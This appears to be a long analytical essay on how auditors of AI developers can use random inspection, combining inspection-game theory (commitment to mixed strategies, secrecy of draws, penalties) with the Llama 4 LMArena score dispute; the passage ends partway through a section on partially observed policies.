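# Random inspection of AI developers: committing to a mixed strategy and merely being able to randomise

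## What random inspection is meant to do, and who knows what

In random inspection, an auditor with too many reports to check picks some by chance and examines those closely. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm or a government institute. The reports come from an AI developer and describe an AI system it builds. The auditor wants to prevent misreports, which are reports that the developer knows to be false or selectively favourable. Random inspection is meant to give the developer a reason to make every report honest, because it cannot tell which ones the auditor will pick.

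Game theorists took up this problem in the 1960s for arms control, where an inspector had to police a treaty with only a few visits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Audit Games* (2013) applies similar reasoning to hospitals that check which employees have opened patients' records. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies it to AI systems that report on themselves month after month.

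### What developers report, and what outsiders can check

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post announcing its Llama 4 models, is a fair sample of what developers publish. It gives scores on capability tests in coding, reasoning and mathematics. It gives figures on behaviour: Llama 4 declines to answer on debated political and social topics less than 2% of the time, compared with 7% for the previous model. It also describes the computing power used to train the largest model, Behemoth, giving the number of processors (32,000) and the speed per processor.

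Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others. Anyone with the hardware can rerun a coding test on the two models Meta released. Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Behemoth, which was still in training when Meta published the scores. Confirming from a distance how many processors a company has in its own data centre is even harder.

Developers may also report incidents, meaning failures or misuse discovered after a system is in use. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how third-party audits of AI might work, looks at incident reporting for medical devices, aviation and consumer finance. Such reports help auditors decide where to look, but voluntary reporting can be unreliable and biased. Reports from third parties work best when those parties have good information. With AI, the developer often holds the usage logs, so outsiders may lack this information.

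Auditors cannot check everything, partly because their access is limited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they can usually reach only part of the systems they audit, and that those who work without the company's cooperation have minimal access. Even with better access, there would be too much to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditors with detailed access to a developer's internal work, who would follow code changes, experiments and the allocation of computing power. They would still have a fixed budget and would examine one component, experiment or modification at a time. They could select these by importance, novelty or automated warning signs, or at random, and the paper recommends selecting at least a portion at random so that trends over time are meaningful.

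### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

A dispute from April 2025 shows that a developer can advertise a score from a different model than the one it releases. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. On 5 April, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. In the same sentence of its post, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

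Within days, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out the difference and called the results fake, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters.

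LMArena also had users vote on the downloadable version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version had ranked second, and the downloadable one ranked 32nd on 12 April. The gap in rank exaggerates the difference between them, since neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally. The experimental version also fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, which suggests that it won some of its votes through presentation.

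It remains unclear whether this was a misreport in the sense defined above. Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, which is evidence against an outright falsehood, but its post did not explain how that version differed from the one on offer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and VentureBeat quotes him blaming uneven quality on implementations that still needed work. His reply did not address the choice of version. The most damaging remark came later from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports on the interview and adds that, by his own account,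 LeCun had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the first Llama. His remark is evidence of what a senior colleague believed, but it does not establish what the team intended.

A wider dispute followed when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a developer that can choose to publish only its best result will look better than it is. They also found no guarantee that a listed model matched the one available to the public. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and estimates that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a gain that shrinks as new votes arrive. Both sides had a stake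 in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* ranks only generally available models and marks a score as preliminary if voters cast their votes before the model's release.

Complaints prompted LMArena's check, rather than a random draw. The check was easy because Meta had published the model that LMArena needed to test. An auditor who doubts a claim about an unreleased model or an internal incident cannot check it this way.

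### The terms

Suppose a developer files one report a month and the auditor has the resources to examine about one in five. Each month the auditor rolls a ten-sided die and inspects on a one or a two. The inspection policy is the rule "inspect with probability 0.2". The realised schedule is the set of months in which the die comes up one or two.

The policy is a mixed strategy. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) defines this as a probability distribution over pure actions, which are definite choices such as "inspect the March report". A randomisation device is anything that produces a random outcome, such as the die or a number generator. The auditor doesn't have to act on that outcome. After rolling a one, the auditor can still decide not to inspect because the developer has always seemed honest and an inspection would take a week of staff time.

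Commitment would stop the auditor from skipping inspections. An auditor is committed if it is bound in advance to a course of action and cannot depart from it even when departing would benefit it. A committed auditor must carry out whatever inspections the random draw selects, while an uncommitted one may have the same die and announce the same probability but still decides each time whether to inspect. Good intentions are not enough, because something outside the auditor's discretion has to hold it to the draw, such as a statute or a third party that can see the die.

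Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which one side may break a rule and the other may pay to check. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing only its own strategy.

In most inspection games, no pair of definite choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. If the auditor always inspects, the developer's best response is to report truthfully. If the developer always reports truthfully, the auditor's best response is to save the money and stop inspecting. The developer then gains by misreporting, which makes inspection worthwhile again. When both sides are free to choose, the only equilibrium is for both to randomise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows for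 one family of such games that an inspector who can commit to a mixed strategy keeps the other side honest for as long as inspections remain, as the next section explains in detail.

### Four questions about a random inspection

People use the phrase "random inspection" for arrangements that differ in who is bound and in who knows what. Four questions separate them.

| Question | If yes | If no |
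|---|---|---|
| Is the auditor bound to the inspection policy? | The auditor carries out every inspection that the draw selects. | The auditor can ignore the draw when an inspection looks like a waste. |
| Does the developer know the inspection policy? | The developer can calculate its risk for each report. | The developer has to guess the probability of inspection. |
| Does the developer know the realised schedule? | The developer can be honest when an inspection is due and misreport otherwise. | Any report may turn out to be one that the auditor examines. |
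| Can the developer bind itself to anything? | The developer can fix in advance how it will report. | The developer decides each report when it falls due, whatever it promised. |

The classical theory tends to answer the first two questions together. Avenhaus and colleagues describe "leadership" as the inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it, and *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector tells the other side the procedure. That is a natural assumption for arms control, where the parties negotiate the procedure. But commitment and announcement can occur separately. A confidential instruction may bind an auditor without the developer learning of it, and an auditor may publish a probability without being bound to follow it.

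A developer might still learn the policy by watching, since *Audit Games* names surveillance, along with publication, as a way the audited party comes to know the strategy. Surveillance works for someone who can observe hundreds of audits, but badly for a developer that sees a handful. In the monthly example, the chance of exactly two inspections in a year is about 23% if the true monthly probability is 0.1 and about 17% if it is 0.3, so a developer that has counted two can barely tell which of these probabilities the auditor is using.

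Random audits can become ineffective if the developer knows the schedule. Burnat and Davidson simulate a developer that reports a number over twelve rounds, with audits in four rounds that a computer picks at random. In their main experiments, the developer learns the picks beforehand. One of their simulated developers then reports truthfully in those four rounds and adds 0.05 to its figure (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the other eight, so the auditor observes no discrepancy. When only the probabilities are public and the picks stay private, the auditor does observe discrepancies, because a developer that exaggerates in eight of twelve rounds without knowing the schedule has only a 1 in 495 chance that all four audits fall in its truthful rounds.

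The same benchmark also assumes that the developer commits to a complete reporting plan after the auditor has committed to its policy. Real developers are seldom bound in this way. A developer could lodge its test plan with an outside body before running the tests, which would bind it to report on those tests and no others. Without some such arrangement, the auditor can place little reliance on a promise to report honestly, because the developer can break it whenever leaving something out would help its case. In the hard case for AI, the developer cannot see the schedule, bind itself, or hold the auditor to the draw.

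### Deterring a misreport and detecting one

An inspection can detect a misreport after the developer has made it. The prospect of inspection can also deter misreporting by making truthful reporting the better choice for the developer. In the arms-control literature, the aim was deterrence. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that will "induce legal behavior".

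Detection is largely a matter of sampling. If a fraction *f* of a large pool of items is faulty and the auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming that examining a faulty item always reveals the fault. A 95% chance of finding one takes 59 audits if 5% of items are faulty and 299 if 1% are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* expresses its audit budget this way. The formula holds whether or not anybody at the developer knows audits exist.

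An inspection can miss an exaggeration. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the auditor flags a discrepancy only if it exceeds a margin for statistical noise, which is wider when the developer bases its report on fewer cases. For a reported value of 0.5, and with no further tolerance, the margin is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and about 0.10 with 100. An auditor would therefore flag an exaggeration of 0.05 if the report were based on 1,000 cases, but not if it were based on 100.

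Deterrence depends on what the developer believes beforehand. The developer has to think inspection likely enough, expect the inspection to find the fault, and stand to lose more if caught than it gains if not. A strict policy that the developer has never heard of may detect many misreports without deterring any. An auditor with a reputation for being strict may also deter misreports that it would never have found. A year in which an auditor finds nothing wrong is therefore hard to interpret, because the auditor may have deterred every misreport or missed several.

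To know whether the threat of inspection deterred a developer from misreporting, one needs to know what the developer stood to gain and lose, and how it would have reported without that threat. Burnat and Davidson assign no gains or penalties to either side, so their simulations can show which misreports an audit would catch, but not whether the prospect of an audit would have deterred the developer.

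## Theory: being bound to a random policy and merely being able to randomise

### Conitzer's example

Once both sides' gains and losses have numbers, the value of commitment can be calculated. The simplest illustration is a game without auditing, from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), in which the first player picks a row and the second picks a column. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

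| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up gives the row player one unit more than down whatever the column player does, so she plays up. The column player can work this out, so he plays left, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and the row player also gets 1.

Now suppose the row player commits to down, in a way that she cannot undo and that the column player can see. He prefers right against down, so she gets 2. She has doubled her payoff by giving up the action that was better for her whatever he played. An announcement alone would not achieve this because, as Conitzer points out, she could still switch to up and gain one more unit. The column player would expect the switch and play left.

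She can do better still by committing to a mixture. If she binds herself to play up with probability *p* and down with probability 1 − *p*, left gives the column player an expected payoff of *p* and right gives him 1 − *p*. He prefers right as long as *p* is below one half, so her expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. With *p* at 0.49 she expects 2.49, and her expected payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half.

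Conitzer distinguishes this from randomising over which action to commit to. Suppose the row player publicly tosses a fair coin to choose between up and down, and binds herself to the result. The column player sees the result before he moves, so he answers up with left and down with right. She gets 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would get by simply committing to down. However she weights the coin, her average cannot exceed 2. She can get more than 2 only if the column player knows the odds but not the outcome when he moves.

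Tossing a coin does not help the row player in this game unless she is committed to following it. If she tosses it privately and it selects down, playing up still gives her one unit more, so she plays up. The column player foresees this and plays left, and her payoff is again 1.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy before the other, the follower, responds. The game is named after an economist who studied firms that fix their output before a rival does. The condition that the follower knows the odds but not the outcome goes back at least to von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding work on game theory. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), they imagined an auxiliary game in which one player picks a mixed strategy first, and the other replies knowing the strategy but not its realisation. In an audit,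 this means the developer knows the inspection policy but not the schedule.

### When commitment helps the leader

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that being able to commit to a mixed strategy does not hurt the leader in any finite two-player game, not just Conitzer's. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's Nash equilibrium payoffs when both sides move at once. Committing to a pure strategy can hurt, as it would for a player who committed to rock in rock-paper-scissors.

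The theorem includes the words "as a set" because the follower may have several equally good replies, and the leader's payoff can depend on which one he picks. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which the theorem compares with the range of Nash payoffs. In generic games, meaning those without coincidental ties, the interval is a single number.

Conitzer gives the intuition. If the leader commits to her strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action that the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best reply. If he breaks ties in her favour, or if she can get him to choose the reply she prefers by adjusting her probabilities slightly, she does at least as well as in the equilibrium. She may do better still with a different commitment.

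The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted adviser draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action, with the odds set so that each player wants to follow the advice. The leader's best commitment is at least as good for her as the best correlated equilibrium. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed why by writing both problems as lists of constraints. A correlated equilibrium must give both players reason to follow the advice, whereas a commitment has to satisfy only the follower's constraints because the leader is already bound. Removing the leader's constraints can't lower her best achievable payoff.

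In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the leader gains nothing by committing. The follower's best reply is also the one that hurts the leader most, so the leader's best commitment is the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this guarantee equals what the leader would get if both sides moved at once. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to playing each move with probability one third neither gains nor loses by telling the opponent these probabilities.

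In a zero-sum inspection game from von Stengel, the inspector does equally well whether or not he is bound to his random policy. He can make one visit over two periods, and the other side intends one violation. He loses 1 if the violation succeeds and gains 1 if he catches it. In equilibrium he visits in the first period with probability one third. If the other side violates at once, he expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3. If it waits, it can violate safely in the second period whenever he has already used his visit, and he again expects −1/3.

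Few real inspection problems are zero-sum. An auditor and a developer would both prefer an honest report to a misreport that the auditor catches. Von Stengel treats this as the standard assumption, which Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s, because a caught violation means that inspection has failed to prevent one. When the players share such a preference, committing usually helps. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* shows that, ties aside, if both players mix over all their actions in equilibrium, either can do strictly better by committing, unless their equilibrium strategy already maximises their guaranteed payoff. It also shows that a player who can improve on the Nash payoffs by committing must commit to a mixed strategy to gain the most.

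The guarantee that commitment is harmless holds for two players. An earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), found that it fails with three or more. An auditor that faces several developers can still apply the guarantee to each of them separately if they do not react to one another. If one developer's honesty depends on what its rivals get away with, the guarantee no longer holds.

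### One inspection game and four outcomes

In the following game between an auditor and a developer, the payoffs are illustrative and only their relative sizes matter. The auditor's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Developer reports truthfully | Developer misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor inspects** | −1, 0 | −3, −16 |
| **Auditor does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The auditor loses 1 whenever it inspects. It loses 10 if it misses a misreport and 3, including the 1 for inspecting, if it catches one. The developer gains 4 if the auditor misses its misreport and loses 16 if the auditor catches it. An inspection always reveals a misreport if there is one.

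The result depends on what binds the auditor and on what the developer knows:

| Arrangement | Chance of a misreport | Auditor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor unbound | 0.125 | −1.25 |
| Auditor bound to a known probability of 0.2, draw secret | 0 | −0.2 |
| Auditor bound to inspect every report | 0 | −1 |
| Auditor bound to 0.2, draw revealed before the report | 0.8 | −8.2 |

When the auditor is not bound to a policy, both sides randomise in equilibrium, as in most inspection games. Let *p* be the probability of inspection. A misreport gives the developer 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p*, or 4 − 20*p*, and a truthful report gives it 0, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.2. Let *q* be the probability of a misreport. Inspecting gives the auditor −(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or −1 − 2*q*, and not inspecting gives it −10*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.125, and the auditor's expected payoff is then −1.25.

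Over 1,000 reports, the auditor on average leaves 700 true reports unchecked, checks 175 true reports, misses 100 misreports and catches 25. The missed misreports account for 1,000 of the 1,250 units the auditor loses.

**Bound to 0.2, with the draw secret.** Conitzer describes a general way to find the best commitment: for each action the follower might take, find the leader's best strategy among those that make the follower willing to take it, and then compare the results. To make the developer willing to tell the truth, the auditor must inspect with a probability of at least 0.2. The cheapest such policy is exactly 0.2, which costs it 0.2 per report. If the auditor instead allows misreporting, the best it can do is −8.6. It therefore commits to 0.2, and the developer reports truthfully. (At exactly 0.2 the developer is indifferent between truth and misreporting, a complication that the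 discussion of indifference below takes up.)

The auditor inspects one report in five whether or not it is bound to its policy, so an observer who only counted inspections could not tell the two cases apart. Commitment changes the developer's behaviour, and it saves the auditor the 1.05 units per report that it would otherwise lose by having to tolerate some misreports.

An unbound auditor cannot obtain the same result by announcing the same probability. If the developer believes the announcement and reports truthfully, an inspection lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor does better to skip every inspection that the die selects. A developer that foresees this will misreport and gain 4. An unbound auditor will inspect only if it believes the chance of a misreport is at least one in eight, so the threat of inspection is credible only if some misreporting remains.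 An auditor that wants to keep its reputation over repeated dealings may act differently, as discussed in a later section.

**Being bound to inspect every report** also makes the developer honest, and the auditor's payoff of −1 is slightly better than when it is unbound. But this policy costs five times as much as the random one, and an auditor with the staff to examine only one report in five cannot carry it out.

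If the auditor is bound to inspect with probability 0.2, but the developer learns the result of the draw before it reports, the developer tells the truth when an inspection is due and misreports otherwise. The auditor loses 1 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of −8.2. This is far worse than the result for an auditor that promised nothing, even though the auditor kept its promise in full. The case is another form of Conitzer's public coin. When the follower sees the outcome, randomising has no advantage over the best definite commitment, which here is to inspect everything.

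Even a small risk of a leak makes the random policy much worse for the auditor. If the developer learns the draw in advance with probability *l*, the auditor's expected payoff is −0.2 − 8*l*. A 5% risk triples the expected loss, from 0.2 to 0.6. At 10%, the random policy is no better than inspecting every report, and at about 13% it is no better than being unbound. The draw needs to stay secret only until the developer has filed its report. Publishing it afterwards does no harm in this game and would let others check that the auditor had obeyed it.

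Having an outside body make the draw and advise the auditor when to inspect achieves nothing in this game unless the body can hold the auditor to the draw. An auditor free to ignore the advice will inspect when told to only if misreports are common enough at those times. The developer, if it is advised too, will follow advice to be truthful only if inspections are common enough when it receives that advice. Both sides will follow all their advice only at the probabilities of the ordinary equilibrium, where the developer misreports 12.5% of the time and the payoff is −1.25.

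All of this assumes that the developer knows the auditor is bound. The next section covers what happens when the developer cannot see the commitment.

### Why the auditor leads

One objection to Stackelberg games is that the payoffs don't determine who gets to commit, which matters a great deal in the inspection game. Suppose the developer could openly bind itself to misreport with probability 0.12. The auditor would then get −1.24 from inspecting and −1.20 from not inspecting, so it would never inspect. The developer would gain 0.48 per report, compared with nothing in the ordinary equilibrium.

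Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, gave a reason to rule this out. The inspected side has already promised to do its duty, so it cannot make threats by announcing that it will break its word. For example, a developer with a legal duty to report accurately can hardly publish a policy of misreporting 12% of the time. The inspector has made no such promise and can announce a mixed strategy in advance. Avenhaus and colleagues consider leadership a natural concept for inspection games, and this difference between the two sides suggests why.

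The argument shows only that the developer cannot lead. To lead, the auditor needs a device that decides whether to inspect with a probability that others can verify, such as the "roulette wheel" von Stengel describes. The auditor must also be bound to do whatever the device selects.

If a developer could bind itself to tell the truth, the auditor would not need to inspect it. In this game the developer expects a payoff of 0 in equilibrium anyway, so it would have no reason to object to being bound or to volunteer for it.

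### Heavier penalties

Punishing misreporting more severely does not make it rarer in the unbound equilibrium. Suppose the developer loses 36 instead of 16 when the auditor catches a misreport. A misreport now gives the developer 4(1 − *p*) − 36*p*, or 4 − 40*p*, which equals 0 when *p* is 0.1, so the auditor inspects half as often as before. The probability of a misreport stays at 0.125 because it depends on the auditor's payoffs, which have not changed. The auditor still expects −1.25.

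The auditor even misses more misreports under the heavier penalty. On average, 1,000 reports still include 125 misreports, but the auditor now misses between 112 and 113 of them, up from 100.

Tsebelis (1990) drew attention to this result in a model of criminals and police, concluding that under a wide range of conditions a more severe penalty has no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium. This conclusion contradicted the usual economic analysis of crime. As Spengler recounts, Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with the minimum effort at detection. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result from two more elaborate models, one in which each side lacked some information about the other and one in which the players had more than two strategies. In both, penalties affected the behaviour of the police but left crime unchanged.

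The developer's rate of misreporting also doesn't depend on how much it gains from an undetected misreport, as *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) emphasises. If that gain doubles to 8, the unbound auditor inspects one report in three, and the developer still misreports one time in eight. The paper calls this result a paradox and re-examines it with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. This approach seems better suited to a city's police and public than to one auditor and a few developers.

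*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a working paper on tax evasion, uses Tsebelis's model but calls its conclusion misleading and warns that probabilities in strategic settings are tricky to interpret. One difficulty is that, in the example, an inspection probability of 0.2 gives the developer the same expected payoff from any rate of misreporting, so it has no reason to choose 0.125 over any other rate. The equilibrium rate is 0.125 because only that rate leaves the auditor willing to randomise.

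Another difficulty is that Tsebelis's result describes only the point at which behaviour settles, if it does settle, and a heavier penalty might well deter misreports for some time before then. On the day the penalty rises to 36, the auditor is still inspecting with probability 0.2, so a developer would expect to lose 4 by misreporting. A sensible developer stops, and misreports again only once the auditor has noticed the improvement and begun to inspect less.

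The paradox also requires that the penalty not affect the auditor's own payoffs. If the auditor kept part of the fine, so that its payoff from catching a misreport rose from −3 to +1, the equilibrium rate of misreporting would fall from one in eight to one in twelve. If every inspection cost 0.5 less instead, the rate would halve to one in sixteen. Reducing misreporting to an unbound auditor therefore requires giving that auditor a stronger incentive to inspect.

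The paradox disappears when the auditor is bound to its policy. With a penalty of 36, the auditor can commit to an audit probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The developer still reports truthfully, and the policy costs half as much. This agrees with Becker, who took the probability of detection as given, because a binding policy fixes that probability. Whether heavier fines for misreporting would make AI developers more honest, or only lead auditors to audit less often, therefore depends partly on whether the auditors are bound to a policy.

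### The developer's indifference at 0.2

The bound auditor's payoff of −0.2 depends on the developer telling the truth when it is indifferent between truth and misreporting. When the probability of inspection is exactly 0.2, both give the developer 0, so misreporting is an equally good reply, but it gives the auditor −8.6.

Maschler assumed that an indifferent follower would choose the reply that is better for the leader. Von Stengel gives a stronger argument. If the developer did anything other than tell the truth at 0.2, the auditor could raise the inspection probability slightly and make telling the truth strictly better for the developer. Because any increase, however small, would be enough, the only consistent solution is one in which the developer already tells the truth at 0.2. The argument is sound as equilibrium theory, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on an indifferent company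 to choose the truth.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, showed how common the problem is. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader strictly worse off. When they held the follower's payoffs fixed and drew the leader's at random from a continuous distribution, the leader had, with probability one, a single best commitment, which was either a definite action or an unstable mixture. When they drew both players' payoffs at random, every best commitment was, with probability one, either a stable definite action or an unstable mixture.

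The inspection game shows why. When the inspection probability is above 0.2, the developer is truthful and further inspections are unnecessary, so the auditor wants to lower it. Below 0.2 the developer misreports, so the auditor wants to raise it. The best policy is at the boundary, where the developer is indifferent. In general, as long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so it is highest at an end of the range. A mixture can therefore be the unique best commitment only where the follower's reply is about to change. It would be stable there only if the leader happened to get the same payoff from both replies, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random.

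The damage is also rarely small. Bulinski and colleagues proved that if the leader's payoffs are spread over a wide range, an unstable mixture with only a small gap between the good and the bad reply is unlikely. In the inspection game the gap is 8.4, or 42 times the cost of the policy.

The auditor can fix this by announcing a slightly higher probability. At 0.21, a misreport gives the developer 4 × 0.79 − 16 × 0.21, which is −0.2, so reporting truthfully is now its only best reply. The auditor's expected payoff is −0.21. It gives up 0.01 so that it no longer depends on how the developer chooses between two equal options. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown that this works in generic games, since a leader can get as close as she likes to the ideal payoff even if the follower breaks every tie against her.

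Bulinski and colleagues warn against committing too close to the boundary, because a follower that is careless, or willing to sacrifice a little, may still choose the harmful reply. At an inspection probability of 0.21, a developer that misreports loses only 0.2, much less than the 4 it hopes to gain. They point to work on "robust" commitments, where the leader assumes that the follower may choose any reply within some margin of its best one. To make telling the truth better for the developer by more than 1 unit, the auditor has to inspect with a probability above 0.25.

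In practice, the auditor's ignorance of the developer's payoffs is probably a better reason for a wide margin. An auditor can only estimate what a flattering benchmark score is worth to a company. If the developer's gain from a misreport is really 5, the boundary moves from 0.2 to about 0.24. A developer facing an auditor bound to 0.21 then misreports every time, and the auditor's expected payoff is about −8.5. A policy of 0.3 lowers the auditor's expected payoff by 0.3 and deters any developer whose gain is below about 6.9. Inspecting somewhat too often lowers the auditor's expected payoff by a few hundredths of a unit, while inspecting slightly too seldom can lower it by more than 8, so an auditor in doubt should choose the higher probability.

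Imperfect inspections have a similar effect. If an inspection reveals a misreport only half the time, the auditor must inspect with probability 0.4 to give the developer the same one-in-five chance of being caught. If inspections reveal fewer than one in five misreports, even inspecting every report will not deter this developer.

### A fixed number of inspections

So far the auditor has made a separate draw for each report. Many auditors instead have a fixed number of inspections for the year, and the developer can count how many they have used. In von Stengel's model of this case, an inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods, the other side sees each visit, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation. When the inspector commits to a mixed strategy, the other side complies until the inspections run out and then violates freely.

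For twelve monthly reports and one inspection, with a penalty four times the gain as in the game above, von Stengel's formula puts the inspection in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/16 and in the twelfth with probability 5/16. The last month gets more weight because an inspector with an unused visit in December is certain to use it. A developer that intends one misreport reports honestly until the inspection has taken place, then misreports without risk of being caught. It succeeds if the inspection comes before December, a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. If it misreports in every month after the inspection, it expects a little over four successful misreports in the year.

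Commitment still helps the auditor. Suppose the auditor loses 1 from a missed misreport and 0.3 from a caught one. When the developer intends a single misreport, the auditor's expected loss is 0.94 if it is unbound and 0.69 if it is bound. The developer's expected gain is the same in both cases. A bound auditor never catches a misreport in this model, because the developer waits until misreporting is safe.

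The inspector's probabilities depend on the number of months and inspections left and on the ratio of penalty to gain. They do not depend on how many violations the other side intends or has already committed without being caught. This is fortunate, since the inspector cannot know about misreports in months it did not check. Von Stengel proves that this property holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain from each violation. With a flat fine for every misreport, the inspector's best policy would depend on facts it cannot observe.

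The weakness comes from the fixed stock of inspections. In his conclusions, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomisation device. With an independent draw each month, a developer inspected in January faces the same probability in February, so it is never safe from inspection. However, the auditor's workload becomes unpredictable. An auditor that draws each of twelve monthly reports with probability 0.2 expects 2.4 inspections a year, but it has about a 7% chance of having to carry out five or more, and a binding policy obliges it to find the staff for all of them.

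## Theory: when the developer cannot see the commitment

The auditor in the inspection game gained from committing to a mixed strategy because the developer knew about the commitment. According to Conitzer, in a Stackelberg model the leader must be unable to go back on her commitment, and the follower must see it before he moves. An auditor may meet only the first requirement, because its instructions are confidential or because the developer has read them but doubts that anyone enforces them.

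### A secret draw and a secret policy

The auditor should hide the result of the random draw until the developer has filed its report, for the reasons given in the previous section. The auditor should not hide its inspection policy, because a stricter policy deters the developer only if the developer thinks inspection has become more likely.

Suppose a ministry gives the auditor a confidential instruction to inspect with probability *p*, and enforces it strictly. The developer knows the payoffs but not the instruction, and misreports with probability *q*. Because the developer cannot react to *p*, *q* does not depend on it. The auditor's expected payoff is −10*q* + *p*(8*q* − 1). The bracket is negative when *q* is below 1/8 and positive when *q* is above it, so the ministry does best to set *p* to 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

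If the developer guesses that the ministry has written 0.2, the best figure for a public instruction, and reports truthfully, the ministry can save the cost of every inspection by writing 0 instead, which nobody outside would notice. A developer that expects this will misreport, and the two sides are back in the cycle of the ordinary inspection game. The only equilibrium is *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.125, the same as for an unbound auditor. The bracketed term is then zero, so the auditor expects −1.25 whatever figure the ministry writes, and gains nothing by giving up its discretion.

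This assumes that the developer's beliefs are correct, which they may not be when an auditor is new. If the ministry secretly orders an inspection probability of 0.3 and the developer believes it is 0.1, the developer misreports every time and the auditor's expected payoff is −7.9. A developer that overestimates the probability may report honestly even when misreporting would benefit it, but an auditor can hardly rely on that.

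The auditor's inspection rate is 0.2 whether or not the developer can see the policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves a similar result for games in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. The defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Under this condition, a defender who cannot tell whether attackers are watching can use the same strategy either way.

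This result gives an auditor limited reassurance, because the same inspection rate keeps the developer honest only if the developer sees the commitment. The proof also holds only for a single attack. In computer tests by Korzhyk and colleagues, the best commitment was often not a Nash strategy when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as a developer that files many reports can.

They also point out that a follower who sees the policy needs to know only his own payoffs, while one who cannot see it has to work out what the leader wants. A developer that knows the auditor will inspect with probability 0.21 can ignore what inspections cost the auditor, but one that doesn't know the probability has to estimate that cost to guess how often the auditor will inspect.

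### A small chance that the policy comes out

Few policies stay completely secret, since staff change jobs and legislatures ask questions. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) models a follower who sees the leader's mixed strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader has to choose her strategy without knowing whether the follower will see it.

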